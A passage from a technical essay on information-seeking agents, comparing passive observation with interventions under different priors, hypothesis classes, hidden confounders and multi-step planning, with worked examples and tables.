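Even a score-equivalent prior affects how much information the agent expects to gain from an intervention. Suppose X and Y have agreed in all 20 of the agent's observations, half of them with X=1. The expected gain from do(X=1) is 0.11 bits with two imaginary observations in each cell, as in the earlier table, and 0.28 bits with a tenth of an observation in each. Under the lighter prior, a disagreement is much less likely if X causes Y, so seeing one after do(X=1) would shift the odds by a factor of 51 instead of 3.5. Herlau warns that underestimating the probability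 of rare events can make an agent overconfident, and that with few observations a heavy prior can change which intervention looks best.

### What an agent believes after watching forever

With enough observations, the agent learns the joint distribution of X and Y exactly. Under the uniform prior, its belief in "X causes Y" then settles at

c(1 − c) / ( a(1 − a) + c(1 − c) )

where a is the natural frequency of X=1 and c is that of Y=1, assuming equal belief in the two directions at the start. If X=1 occurs 10% of the time and Y=1 occurs half the time, the agent ends up 74% sure that X causes Y. It would reach the same figure if Y caused X and produced the same joint distribution. Averaged over the joint distributions that the agent considers possible, unlimited watching has an expected gain of about 0.09 bits (by numerical integration), and the other 0.91 bits still require an intervention.

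Lungu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two variables with linear links and normal noise. Suppose X causes Y, and let w, v, σ² and V again stand for the link's strength, X's variance, the variance of the noise in Y, and Y's total variance. A model in which Y causes X fits equally well if it has strength wv/V and noise of variance vσ²/V. As observations accumulate, the agent's belief in the true direction converges with probability one to

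1 / (1 + R), where R = (v/V) × (prior density of the matching mechanisms if Y causes X) / (prior density of the true mechanisms if X causes Y)

Both models fit the data equally well, so the likelihoods cancel and only the priors remain. The factor v/V accounts for the change of variables between the two descriptions. The theorem requires smooth priors and a real link. For larger graphs, the paper states that the agent's belief concentrates on the true equivalence class, while the prior determines how that belief divides among the class's members.

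To see how much can depend on the prior, suppose the agent gives the link's strength a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, gives each variance an exponential prior with mean 1, and uses the same priors for both directions. Let X cause Y with w = 2 and v = σ² = 1, where Y is a length in feet. The agent's belief in the true direction settles at 0.95. Recording the same lengths in yards divides every value of Y by three, and the belief settles at 0.39. The agent now favors the wrong direction, although the system has not changed. Lungu and colleagues likewise found a simulated case in which the data favored the wrong direction.

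This result does not conflict with Markov equivalence, because an observer still cannot identify the direction by checking whether the agent's belief settles above one half. Both directions can produce the same joint distributions, and the agent reaches the same verdict whichever direction produced the data. That verdict must be wrong for one of them, and the observer cannot tell which without knowing the true mechanisms, which they do not.

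An agent can therefore expect to learn something about causal direction from observation, even though observational data cannot settle the question. In the earlier split of uncertainty into class and member, the term for what observation reveals about the member is no longer zero. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because if nature drew mechanisms from the agent's prior, some joint distributions would arise more often from one direction than from the other. Observation teaches the agent less about direction as it learns the joint distribution, and eventually its belief about direction stops changing, a limit that interventions do not have. The exponential rates given earlier for mixing observational and interventional data hold under any smooth prior that gives the true mechanisms positive density.

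### Can a prior carry real knowledge about direction?

Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, defend priors that make observation informative. They assume independent causal mechanisms, which means that knowing how the cause is distributed tells you nothing about how the effect responds to it. For example, learning how often it rains should not change your beliefs about how wet a street gets when it rains. The prior for "X causes Y" should therefore be a product of one prior for X's distribution and another for Y's response to X.

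If the agent rewrites such a model in the opposite order, as a distribution for Y and a response of X to Y, the two parts usually depend on each other because both are derived from the same original mechanisms. Dhir and colleagues prove that when they do, the two directions cannot assign the same probability to every data set. The marginal likelihood can then favor one direction, even when each could fit any joint distribution perfectly.

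Score-equivalent priors are the exception because their mechanisms stay independent whichever variable is treated as the cause. For linear models with normal noise, Dhir and colleagues cite Geiger and Heckerman's proof that essentially only the normal-Wishart family has this property. A researcher who chooses another prior with independent mechanisms therefore makes observation informative about causal direction, perhaps unintentionally.

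How often the agent would be wrong depends on how much the two directions' predictions overlap. If it starts with equal belief in each and picks the more probable one after seeing the data, its probability of error is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the probabilities that the two directions give to data sets. With complete overlap the agent is guessing, and with no overlap it is always right. This average assumes that nature follows the prior. Otherwise, the true error rate can differ from the calculated one by up to half the sum of two distances, each measuring how far the real data distribution for one direction is from the agent's model of it.

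Dhir and colleagues tested the idea with a flexible model based on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. On 100 data sets drawn from the model itself, the estimated error rate was close to zero. They then scored how well the model ranked pairs by direction on five benchmarks that it had not generated, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored between 78.3 and 98.9 and had the best result on four of the five. Its lowest score was on a collection of real cause-and-effect pairs.

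A method whose assumptions fit the data poorly can do worse than guessing. One that assumes linear links and non-Gaussian noise scored 3.3 on one benchmark, so it ranked nearly all the pairs the wrong way round. Under its assumptions, observation was highly informative about direction, but the information was false.

The feet-and-yards example shows that the prior can make an arbitrary choice of units count as evidence. Dhir and colleagues recommend rescaling both variables to mean 0 and variance 1 before comparing directions. In a linear model with normal noise, this leaves only the correlation, which is the same in both directions. If the agent uses the same prior for both directions, it learns nothing about direction from watching. The flexible model that Dhir and colleagues used still worked on rescaled data because it could use the shape of the relation between the variables.

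It is reasonable to let a prior make observation informative when the prior expresses knowledge about the mechanisms. If a researcher chose the prior for convenience, the agent may observe when it should intervene, and become more confident without good reason.

### Dogmatic priors

Some priors can stop an agent from ever trying an action, even though they rule nothing out. Leike and Hutter (2015) construct one in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, the reward-maximizing agent introduced earlier. AIXI's prior gives some probability to every computable environment, but there are many ways to distribute that probability.

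The construction starts with any computable policy, such as "always play slot machine A", and adds an environment that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, this environment gives zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior assigns this environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε) and leaves ε/(1 + ε) for the agent's ordinary beliefs, where ε is a small number.

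Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, from departing from the policy. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects an average reward above ε from doing so. Playing machine A never lowers the probability the agent assigns to the threatening environment, because that environment and the agent's ordinary beliefs give the same predictions about A. With ε = 0.1, an agent that expects 0.2 from machine A will never try machine B, even if B would give a reward of 0.9 every time.

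Leike and Hutter show that the problem affects Bayesian reward-seeking agents generally, not only AIXI. Exceptions include an agent that predicts a sequence and cares only about the next reward, since a threat about the future cannot deter it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restricts the general claim to environments where an agent cannot always recover from its mistakes.

Adding exploration for its own sake helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) also seeks reward, but explores according to expected information gain. If its hypothesis class contains the true environment, its performance approaches the best possible with probability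 one. But Leike and Hutter point out that another exploring agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

The same threat has nearly the opposite effect on an agent that values only information. The agent is unsure whether departing from the policy would trigger the threat, and it could find out by departing once. Suppose the threatening environment shows a blank screen after a departure and the ordinary environments never do. The expected information gain from departing once is then the entropy of the agent's belief in the threat.

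| ε | Belief in the threat | Most reward expected from departing | Information expected from departing once (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.440 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

A stronger dogma makes the test less informative, just as confidence did in the two-variable example, but never reduces its value to zero. That value stays the same while the agent follows the policy, because its belief in the threat does not change. But the information from following the policy runs out, unlike the reward from slot machine A, which can average 0.2 forever. An agent that starts with 5 bits of uncertainty cannot expect to gain more than 5 bits in total, whatever it does, so it can expect at most about 11 steps that each offer 0.44 bits or more. An agent that always takes the most informative next action will therefore eventually depart from the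 policy, although with ε = 0.001 this could take more than 400 steps.

This argument requires the agent's initial uncertainty to be finite. If the policy supplied new facts forever, at 1 bit per step, the agent might never run a test worth 0.44 bits. An agent that plans ahead would also do better to learn what it can from the policy first and test the threat last, because a screen that stays blank forever would end its learning.

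This fits Orseau and colleagues' earlier result that their information-seeking agent learns what untried actions would do. A reward-seeking agent under a dogmatic prior may never learn what machine B pays. An information-seeking agent with finite uncertainty would avoid B forever only if its prior left it nothing to learn there, for example by giving probability zero to every hypothesis that disagrees with the threat.

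## How much does the preference depend on the hypothesis class?

An agent gives no probability to models outside its hypothesis class, so it never expects to learn anything about them. Changing the class can therefore change which action looks most informative, even if the data and the available actions stay the same. In some classes, passive observation is enough to find the direction of a causal arrow. In others, large interventions look less informative, or no intervention can distinguish some of the models.

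### Classes in which watching reveals direction

In a linear model with normal noise of unknown variance, both causal directions between two variables fit any observational data equally well. Lungu and colleagues call this the "Gaussian Trap" and point out that it results from the noise assumption. They credit Shimizu and colleagues (2006) with showing that observation reveals the whole graph if the links are linear and the noise is not normal. Such models are called LiNGAM, for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model", and they assume no hidden common causes.

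Suppose X is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and Y = X + noise, where the noise has the same distribution as X and is independent of it. X can be anywhere between −1 and 1 when Y is 0, but it must be between 0.9 and 1 when Y is 1.9, because the noise cannot exceed 1.

If we instead treat Y as the cause, the best linear formula for the same data is X = Y/2 + noise, but this noise ranges up to 1 either way when Y is 0 and only up to 0.05 either way when Y is 1.9. The size of the noise depends on the supposed cause, which models in this class don't allow, so an agent with enough data can reject this direction. If X and the original noise had been normal, the noise in the reverse model would have had the same spread at every value of Y, and that model would have fitted perfectly.

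The Darmois–Skitovich theorem extends the argument to other distributions. Y and the leftover X − Y/2 are both weighted sums of X and the original noise, and two such sums can be independent only if X and the noise are normal.

Suppose the agent has narrowed the reverse direction to one hypothesis with the same means, variances and correlation as the forward one. Under this reverse hypothesis, Y is evenly spread between −1.41 and 1.41, and X equals Y/2 plus noise evenly spread between −0.71 and 0.71. Each hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over a parallelogram of readings, and the two parallelograms share 83% of their area. A reading in the shared area leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, and a reading anywhere else settles the direction. If the agent starts with equal belief in the two directions, one passive observation therefore has an expected gain of 0.17 bits.

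The table compares this with the earlier pair of normal variables, which have the same correlation.

| Action | Gain, normal noise (bits) | Gain, uniform noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch once | 0 | 0.17 |
| Set X to its average | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Set X to 1 standard deviation above average | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Set X to 2 standard deviations above average | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Set X to 5 standard deviations above average | 0.93 | 1 |

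With uniform noise, the agent learns slightly more by observing passively than by setting X to its average. It still learns most from a large intervention, but now the advantage is speed. One run at 5 standard deviations settles the direction, while passive observation needs about 25 samples for a 99% chance of settling it. If an intervention takes more than 25 times the resources of an observation, passive observation reaches that 99% chance with fewer resources.

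Hoyer and colleagues (2009) extended the idea to nonlinear models, in which Y is a curve f(X) plus noise that does not depend on X. In these models, the curve can reveal the causal direction even if the noise is normal. For example, let Y = X³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is steep near X = 2, so observing Y = 8 determines X to within about a twelfth of a unit. The curve is almost flat near X = 0, so observing Y = 0 leaves X uncertain by about a unit either way. A model with Y as the cause would therefore again need noise whose size depends on Y. A few combinations of curve and noise still fit in both directions. The best known is a straight line with normal noise.

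Observation can also reveal direction in a linear model with normal noise if the agent knows that every variable has the same noise variance. Peters and Bühlmann (2014) proved this for graphs of any size. If there are only two variables and X causes Y with strength w, then X has variance σ² and Y has variance (w² + 1)σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The effect always varies more than the cause, so the agent only has to compare the two variances. With more variables, the one that varies least has no causes among the others. The agent can subtract its influence and repeat the comparison on the rest.

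This rule depends on the units. In the earlier example of lengths, X has variance 1 and causes Y, which has variance 5 in feet and 0.56 in yards. An agent that assumes equal noise variances will become certain that X causes Y when Y is in feet, and that Y causes X when Y is in yards. In yards, each observation eventually adds about 0.56 bits of evidence for the wrong direction, so 20 observations shift the odds by a factor of more than 2,000.

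LiNGAM can fail in a similar way. The data with uniform noise could also come from a system in which Y causes X and the noise in X shrinks as Y approaches its limits, as it might if X cannot go above some ceiling. Setting X would show that X does not cause Y, because Y would not change. But an agent that wrongly considers only linear models with independent noise has already ruled out "Y causes X" from the observations, so it expects to gain 0 bits from setting X and has no reason to run the experiment that would reveal its mistake.

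### How the response changes with the dose

The hypothesis class also affects which intervention the agent chooses. In the earlier dose example, the agent favored the largest permitted dose because it assumed that the response grows in proportion to the dose while the noise stays the same.

Suppose instead that a drug has no effect below some threshold and full effect above it. The agent considers every threshold between 0 and 1 equally likely and can see without error whether the effect appears. At dose d, the probability of an effect is d, so the expected information gain is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability d.

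| Dose | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 |

The best dose is in the middle. The agent learns nothing from the largest dose because it is already sure that the effect will appear. After each result, the agent should test the midpoint of the remaining range. After ten doses, it will have located the threshold to within 1/1,024 of the original range.

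Choosing the dose still helps. If natural doses are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the first observation yields 0.72 bits on average, not far below the 1 bit from the best intervention. But as the agent narrows the range, fewer natural doses fall inside it, and doses outside it provide no new information. After n observations, the remaining range has an average width of 2/(n + 2), so it takes about 2,000 passive observations to narrow the range as much as ten chosen doses can.

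Many responses rise smoothly and then level off, as in the curve y = x/(x + K), where x is the dose and K is the unknown dose that produces half the maximum response. A small change in K shifts the response most when x = K. At 100 times that dose, the response is close to its maximum, and the same change in K shifts it only about 1/25 as much. If the noise is constant, an agent that already has a rough estimate of K should therefore choose a dose close to that estimate.

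Even if the response keeps growing, the noise may grow with it. Suppose y = θx + noise again, but the noise has a standard deviation equal to the dose. Dividing the reading by x gives θ plus noise of standard deviation 1, so every dose above zero is equally informative. A common intermediate case is an instrument with fixed noise plus an error proportional to the reading or the dose. The last column of this table gives the gain if the noise has variance 1 + (0.1x)².

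| Dose x | Constant noise (bits) | Proportional noise (bits) | Fixed noise plus 10% of dose (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 3.33 |

In the intermediate case, a dose of 10 provides most of the available information, and raising the dose from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

Uncertainty about the shape of the response can make an agent prefer large doses again. Suppose the agent considers two models equally likely. In one, the response always equals the dose. In the other, it equals the dose up to 10 and then stays at 10. With noise of standard deviation 1, any dose up to 10 yields 0 bits about which model is right, while a dose of 20 yields almost 1 bit because the two predictions are ten standard deviations apart. The agent therefore chooses a large dose, whereas an agent certain of the second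 model would have no reason to try one.

### Hidden causes and selective samples

If the class includes hidden variables, it may contain models that no experiment can tell apart. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli et al., 2025) works out exactly which ones. It allows for both hidden common causes and selection, where a case appears in the data only if it meets some condition. For example, obesity goes with higher mortality in the general population but could go with lower mortality among hospital patients, because an underweight patient may be seriously ill.

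To make their result as strong as possible, they let the experimenter use a method called Observe&Do. The experimenter records the value a variable takes naturally and then sets it to a chosen value in the same case. In a drug trial, this means asking each person whether they would like the drug before deciding who receives it.

Asking people what they would choose and then intervening can be much more informative than either step alone. In the earlier supplement example, four hypotheses combine a large or small effect with the presence or absence of a hidden cause. The agent could ask people whether they would take the supplement and then give each person the opposite of what they wanted. If their answers are honest, these are the probabilities of staying healthy.

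| Hypothesis | Wanted it, did not get it | Did not want it, got it |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect, no hidden cause | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Small effect, no hidden cause | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Small effect, hidden cause adds to it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Large effect, hidden cause works against it | 0.3 | 0.9 |

All four hypotheses make different predictions in both groups, so repeating this one procedure would eventually provide all 2 bits. A single run has an expected gain of 0.044 bits, compared with 0.008 for watching one person and 0.010 for the better of the two ordinary interventions.

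Yet even Observe&Do cannot separate every pair of structures. The simplest failures involve how hidden variables are connected. For example, if a hidden cause affects two recorded variables, no experiment on those two can show whether it acts on one of them directly or through another hidden variable.

Selection produces a more serious failure. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns students to a hard class or an easy one. Half the students are strong and will score high in either class, and the other half will score low in either. 90% of students stay in a class that suits their ability, and 30% stay in one that doesn't. The researcher has scores only for students who stay, and 75% of them score high in the hard class, compared with 25% in the easy class. The hard class therefore appears to raise scores, even though the choice of class has no effect on anyone's score.

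The data would be the same if the hard class really did raise the chance of a high score from 25% to 75%, and 40% of students left each class regardless of ability. Random assignment does not help, because the students leave after they are assigned. Carey and colleagues prove more generally that a direct arrow from A to B is indistinguishable from a path through selection and a hidden cause of B. This holds provided that A also affects selection in some other way and B also has some other hidden cause. Once an agent has fitted both accounts to the data, any further experiment on the recorded variables has an expected gain of 0 bits about which account is true. To find out, the agent would have to record something new, such as the scores of students who left.

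Their main theorem covers all such cases. They give a procedure that simplifies any graph by merging and removing redundant hidden and selection variables, and prove that two graphs are Observe&Do equivalent if and only if they simplify to the same result. If the results differ, some set of experimental data could come from one graph and not the other, but the agent may not encounter such data. For example, if no recorded variable in the true system affects or varies with any other, the data are compatible with every graph in the class.

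The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows the order in which the recorded variables occur. It also leaves out edge interventions, which change the value that one effect receives from a variable while the variable's other effects receive its natural value. These might separate some of the remaining pairs.

Selection can also make it necessary to observe and intervene on the same case. In an example from the paper, income affects whether people have a bank account or a phone, and having an account makes it easier to get a phone. A researcher opens accounts for some people and then surveys them by phone, asking whether they had an account before. More people answer no than would have without the intervention, because the new accounts bring some poorer people into the sample. The paper gives two structures that differ only in an effect of this kind, and an experimenter who can either observe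 or set a variable in each run, but not both, cannot tell them apart. Without selection, observing in some runs and intervening in others can separate any two structures that Observe&Do can, although it may take longer, as in the supplement example.

### Every computable environment

A very wide hypothesis class may not guarantee that the agent will keep experimenting. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter consider an agent whose hypotheses include every environment, deterministic or random, that a computer program can simulate. The prior gives each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

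Whatever this agent has seen so far, the class contains programs that fit all of it but predict something surprising the first time the agent presses an untried button, and others that fit it equally well but predict something surprising the next time the agent merely looks. Since the class contains both kinds, their existence gives the agent no reason to prefer the button. The preference depends on how much probability each kind keeps.

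In a small example, an agent watches a light that is on. It gives probability 1/2 to the light staying on forever, and probability 1/2 × 1/(t(t + 1)) to the light going off at step t. It also gives probability 1/1,024 to a button ringing a bell, independently of the light. At each step it can either look at the light or press the button. If the light has stayed on until step t, the chance that it goes off at that step is 1/(t + 1)².

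| Step t | Chance that the light goes off | Gain from looking (bits) | Gain from pressing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.811 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 1/121 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| 31 | 1/1,024 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 1/10,201 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

At every step, some hypothesis still predicts that the light is about to go off, but such hypotheses lose probability as the agent watches. The bell hypothesis keeps its probability because watching the light provides no evidence about the button. From step 32 onward, pressing the button is more informative than watching.

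The same thing happens in the full class because of a limit on total prediction error. Let μ be the true environment, w its prior weight, and ξ the agent's predictive distribution. Since ξ is a weighted sum that includes μ, it gives any record x a probability of at least w × μ(x). Therefore

log₂( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ −log₂ w

On average over the records that μ produces, the left side is the divergence of the agent's forecast from the true one. For a long record, this divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, so

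Σₜ E[ D( μ's forecast at step t ‖ ξ's forecast at step t ) ] ≤ −log₂ w

With w = 2^(−K), the right side is K. If the shortest program for the true environment is 200 bits long, the agent's forecasts can fall short of the truth by an expected total of at most 200 bits, however long it watches. The expected number of steps on which they fall short by 0.01 bits or more is therefore at most 20,000. If the environment is deterministic, the agent can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most 200 times.

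The sum includes only the steps the agent takes. If it always watches, its forecasts about watching have to improve, but its forecasts about the button need not. Suppose another program is ten bits longer than the true one and differs from it only in what the button does. Its weight is then 1/1,024 of the true program's weight, and watching never changes that ratio because both programs make the same forecasts about watching.

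The average of the error bound over all environments, weighted by their prior probabilities, is −Σ w log₂ w, the entropy of the prior. As with the dogmatic priors, the total expected gain from watching cannot exceed this entropy. If the entropy is finite, the expected gain from watching again must shrink toward zero. The expected gain from pressing the button does not, because the agent's beliefs in the true program and the longer variant both settle above zero. An agent that always takes the most informative next action will therefore eventually press the button.

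The prior with weights 2^(−K) has infinite entropy. If we number the environments, some simple computable distributions over them have infinite entropy, such as one that gives environment n a probability proportional to 1/(n (log n)²). The weights 2^(−K) are at least a fixed fraction of the probabilities in any such distribution, so their entropy is infinite too. The error bound still holds for each true environment. If each look has finitely many possible outcomes, the average gain from one more look also still tends to zero, because a finite number of hypotheses hold nearly all the prior probability. But the gains no longer have a finite total, so the agent's initial uncertainty doesn't limit how long watching can have a higher expected gain than intervening. Weights proportional to 2^(−1.1K) avoid this problem because they fall fast enough for the entropy to be finite.

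Even a finite limit may be too large to matter, because the shortest program for a realistic environment could be billions of bits long. Its length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds only a constant to the error bound for prediction, but it may permanently affect how a reward-seeking agent acts, as with the dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter. Even for an information-seeking agent, if the surprising button takes 1,000 extra bits to describe in the chosen language, the expected gain from pressing it would stay negligible for an extremely long time. The bound does not apply if no program can simulate the true environment.

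No computer can run this agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate the agent in a weak sense if the agent's lifetime is finite. The program keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on one whose score is as close to the best as we like, but there is no general way to know when this has happened.

The argument also favors any action the agent has not tried, which may not be an intervention. If an agent has held a lever down at every step, its forecasts about holding the lever have improved, but it is still uncertain about what happens when it lets go, so the argument favors releasing the lever and watching.

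## Does the preference survive when the agent plans ahead?

An agent that always takes the most informative next action ignores how that action affects what it can learn later. Breaking an object open may reveal a lot at once but leave nothing to study afterwards, while walking to an unfamiliar place may reveal nothing until the agent arrives. An agent that plans ahead has to count both what it would learn from an action and what it could still learn after it.

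### The value of an action over several steps

Sun and colleagues express this as a recursion. Let h be the history so far, τ the number of steps left, and V(h, τ) the most information the agent can expect to gain in those steps. The value of starting with action a is

Q(h, a, τ) = EIG(a | h) + Σₒ p(o | h, a) × V(hao, τ − 1)

where hao is the history after the agent takes action a and sees outcome o. V(h, τ) is the largest of these values across the available actions, and it is zero when no steps are left. The agent works backwards, finding the best action with one step left, then using that value to find the best action with two, and so on. Sun and colleagues prove that no other policy has a higher expected total over the same number of steps.

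With τ steps left, the agent should therefore prefer an intervention to watching only if

EIG(do(X=x)) − EIG(watch) > E[V(τ − 1) after watching] − E[V(τ − 1) after do(X=x)]

The left side is the immediate advantage of intervening, and the right side is the later learning the agent would lose by doing so. This loss is large if the intervention destroys something the agent could have studied, and negative if it makes something new available, as when an agent unlocks a room full of instruments.

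Looking ahead can also give value to actions that have none on their own. In the earlier supplement example, an agent that wanted to know only whether a hidden cause exists expected to gain 0 bits from either observing or intervening next. If it plans to observe one person and then make another take the supplement, it expects to gain about 0.0001 bits. This is tiny, but an agent that looks two steps ahead can see that it needs both kinds of data.

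### Why gains add only in expectation

The recursion adds gains from different steps as if they were payments. Let p₀ be the agent's original belief, p₁ its belief after one outcome, and p₂ its belief after two. Then log₂(p₂/p₀) = log₂(p₂/p₁) + log₂(p₁/p₀). If we average over what the second outcome might be, the possible values of p₂ average to p₁, which gives

E[ D(p₂ ‖ p₀) ] = D(p₁ ‖ p₀) + E[ D(p₂ ‖ p₁) ]

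The equality holds on average but not for each outcome. Suppose the earlier coin, which is two-headed with probability 0.2 and otherwise fair, lands heads on the first toss.

| Second toss | Probability | Gain from first toss (bits) | Gain from second toss (bits) | Sum (bits) | Final belief's divergence from original (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.667 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.155 | 0.322 |
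| Tails | 0.333 | 0.070 | 0.585 | 0.655 | 0.322 |
| Weighted average | | 0.070 | 0.252 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The sum is too low if the second toss lands heads and too high if it lands tails, but the errors cancel on average. The divergence from the original belief can fall as the agent learns. After ten heads in a row, it is 2.28 bits. If the next toss lands tails, that toss alone moves the agent's belief by 8 bits, but the divergence from the original belief drops to 0.32 bits because the agent favors the fair coin again. Sun and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation of 1,000 draws from a distribution with three possible values. The sum of the one-step gains rises throughout, while the divergence from the original belief goes up and down.

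An agent can therefore treat expected information gains as rewards when it compares plans, but the sum of the gains it has already received does not measure how far its beliefs have moved.

Planning over an unlimited future raises another problem, because the total expected information gain may be infinite. An agent that tosses a coin of unknown bias can keep refining its estimate, and its total expected gain grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of tosses. Sun and colleagues handle this by multiplying the value of later steps by a discount factor γ, which they interpret as the chance that the agent can continue after each step. The discounted total can still be infinite if the environment supplies new sources of information fast enough.

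### An experiment with a long corridor

Solving the recursion exactly is rarely practical, because the work grows as (number of actions × number of outcomes)^τ. With two actions and 60 outcomes, looking five steps ahead means considering about 25 billion sequences. Sun and colleagues therefore use an approximation. At each step, the agent plans as if its current beliefs were fixed, so the expected gain of each action in each state stays the same throughout the plan. It takes the first action of that plan, updates its beliefs and plans again.

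They tested the approximation in a simulated environment with 60 states. Two groups of five states lie at opposite ends of a corridor of 50. Moves along the corridor always succeed, while moves within each group have random results whose probabilities the agent has to learn. The experiment compared four explorers over 4,000 steps:

- One chose between its two actions at random. It drifted back and forth in the corridor and had difficulty crossing.
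- One used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action from the rewards that follow it, with information gain as the reward. It never left its starting group. The corridor stopped being informative after a few attempts, so stepping into it soon looked worse than staying.
- One always took the action with the greatest expected information gain on the next step. It traveled between the two groups.
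- One used the planning approximation. It also traveled between them, and it accumulated information fastest, especially early on.

The greedy explorer probably crossed the corridor because it began with separate beliefs about each state, so each new corridor state was informative on the first visit. The experiment therefore shows that planning was faster, not that greedy exploration fails. The published curves come from one typical run.

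Sun and colleagues also prove that the approximation's values approach the exact ones as the agent gains experience. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability, which rules out actions that permanently end its learning.

### A destructive test

Suppose an agent has a rock with ten layers. Each scan shows whether one layer contains iron. Each layer has a 50% chance of containing it, so scanning a new layer yields 1 bit. Dissolving the rock in acid yields 2 bits by showing which of four equally likely minerals forms its core, but it reveals nothing about the layers and leaves nothing to scan. The agent has no other source of information.

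A greedy agent dissolves the rock immediately, because 2 bits is more than 1. For an agent that plans ahead, the recursion is

V(τ) = max( 2, 1 + V(τ − 1) )

as long as some layers remain unscanned. With one step left, V(1) = 2, so the agent should dissolve the rock. With two steps left, scanning and then dissolving yields 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

| Steps left | Dissolve now (bits) | Scan now, then act optimally (bits) | Best action |
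|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Dissolve |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Scan |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | Scan |
| 11 | 2 | 12 | Scan |

With five steps, the agent scans four times and then dissolves the rock, for a total of 6 bits instead of 2. Scanning on all five steps would yield only 5 bits. With more than eleven steps, the agent has time to spare, but it still has to dissolve the rock at some point after the tenth scan to get all 12 bits.

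So planning delays the destructive test but does not eliminate it. If scanning were a form of passive observation, the greedy agent would intervene immediately, while the planner would observe first and intervene last.

Uncertainty about how long the agent has can make it better to dissolve the rock earlier. Suppose the agent has no fixed deadline but can continue after each step only with probability γ. If it dissolves the rock right away, it gains 2 bits. If it scans once first, its expected gain is 1 + 2γ bits. The agent should therefore dissolve the rock right away if γ is below one half, and scan all ten layers first if γ is above one half.

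The agent would not need to dissolve the rock if it could learn the same thing safely. For example, if another kind of scan could identify the core in one step, dissolving the rock would never have a higher value than that scan, and would have no value after it. But an agent that values only information has no reason to preserve the rock once there is nothing left to scan.

### Avoiding traps

Dissolving the rock puts the agent in a trap, a state that it cannot leave and that cuts off later options. Orseau and colleagues state that their information-seeking agent, which considers a countable class of possibly random environments, avoids actions that lead to such traps. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explains that an agent whose only goal is to predict its future accurately might enter a trap where every action leads to the same observations, because prediction is easy there. An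 information-seeking agent would gain nothing from entering, because it would have nothing left to learn there.

In the recursion, V is zero once the agent is in such a trap, so entering it is worth only the information gained on the way in. If the agent already knows what it would see, that is 0 bits, and any action that gives it information is better. If entering the trap is informative, the agent has to weigh that information against what it could still learn by staying out. This is how the planner can delay dissolving the rock and still do it in the end.

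This calculation protects the agent only from traps it expects. Suppose an agent has ten steps to study a machine. Watching it gives 1 bit per step, and pressing a button gives 1.5 bits. After the agent sees the result of a press, there is a 30% chance that the machine breaks and the agent can learn nothing more.

| What the agent believes about a press | Its plan | Total it expects (bits) | True average total (bits) |
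|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of breaking the machine | Watch eight times, then press twice | 10.55 | 10.55 |
| No chance of breaking the machine | Press ten times | 15 | 4.86 |

The agent that is wrong about the risk would have learned more by watching throughout, which yields 10 bits. More planning would not help it, because the recursion uses the agent's own forecasts at every step. Experience may not help either, because each press that leaves the machine intact is evidence that pressing is safe, and the agent finds out otherwise only when a press breaks the machine.

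An agent may also be unable to represent a danger at all. Orseau points out that the standard framework places the agent's computation outside its environment. The agent can still predict that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and stop it from acting. But if a blow or a modified memory changed how the agent computes, it might act differently than it had assumed when planning.

### Predicting actions it does not take

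Orseau and colleagues show that their agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. A short argument shows why planning for information has this effect, at least if the prior has finite entropy.

Let H be that entropy, and suppose the agent discounts later gains by a factor γ per step. Let Vₜ be the value of its best plan at step t. This is a sum of the gains it expects from that step onward, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. If we add up Vₜ over all steps, each gain is counted at most 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ) times. The gains themselves have an expected total of at most H, so

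Σₜ E[Vₜ] ≤ H / (1 − γ)

With 5 bits of initial uncertainty and γ = 0.9, the right side is 50, so the agent can expect its best plan to be worth at least 0.5 bits on at most 100 steps.

Vₜ is the value of the best plan, so every other plan must be worth at most that much. As Vₜ shrinks toward zero, so does what the agent expects to learn from plans it never carries out. The expected gain from a plan is also at least

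(belief in the true environment) × D( true forecast ‖ agent's forecast )

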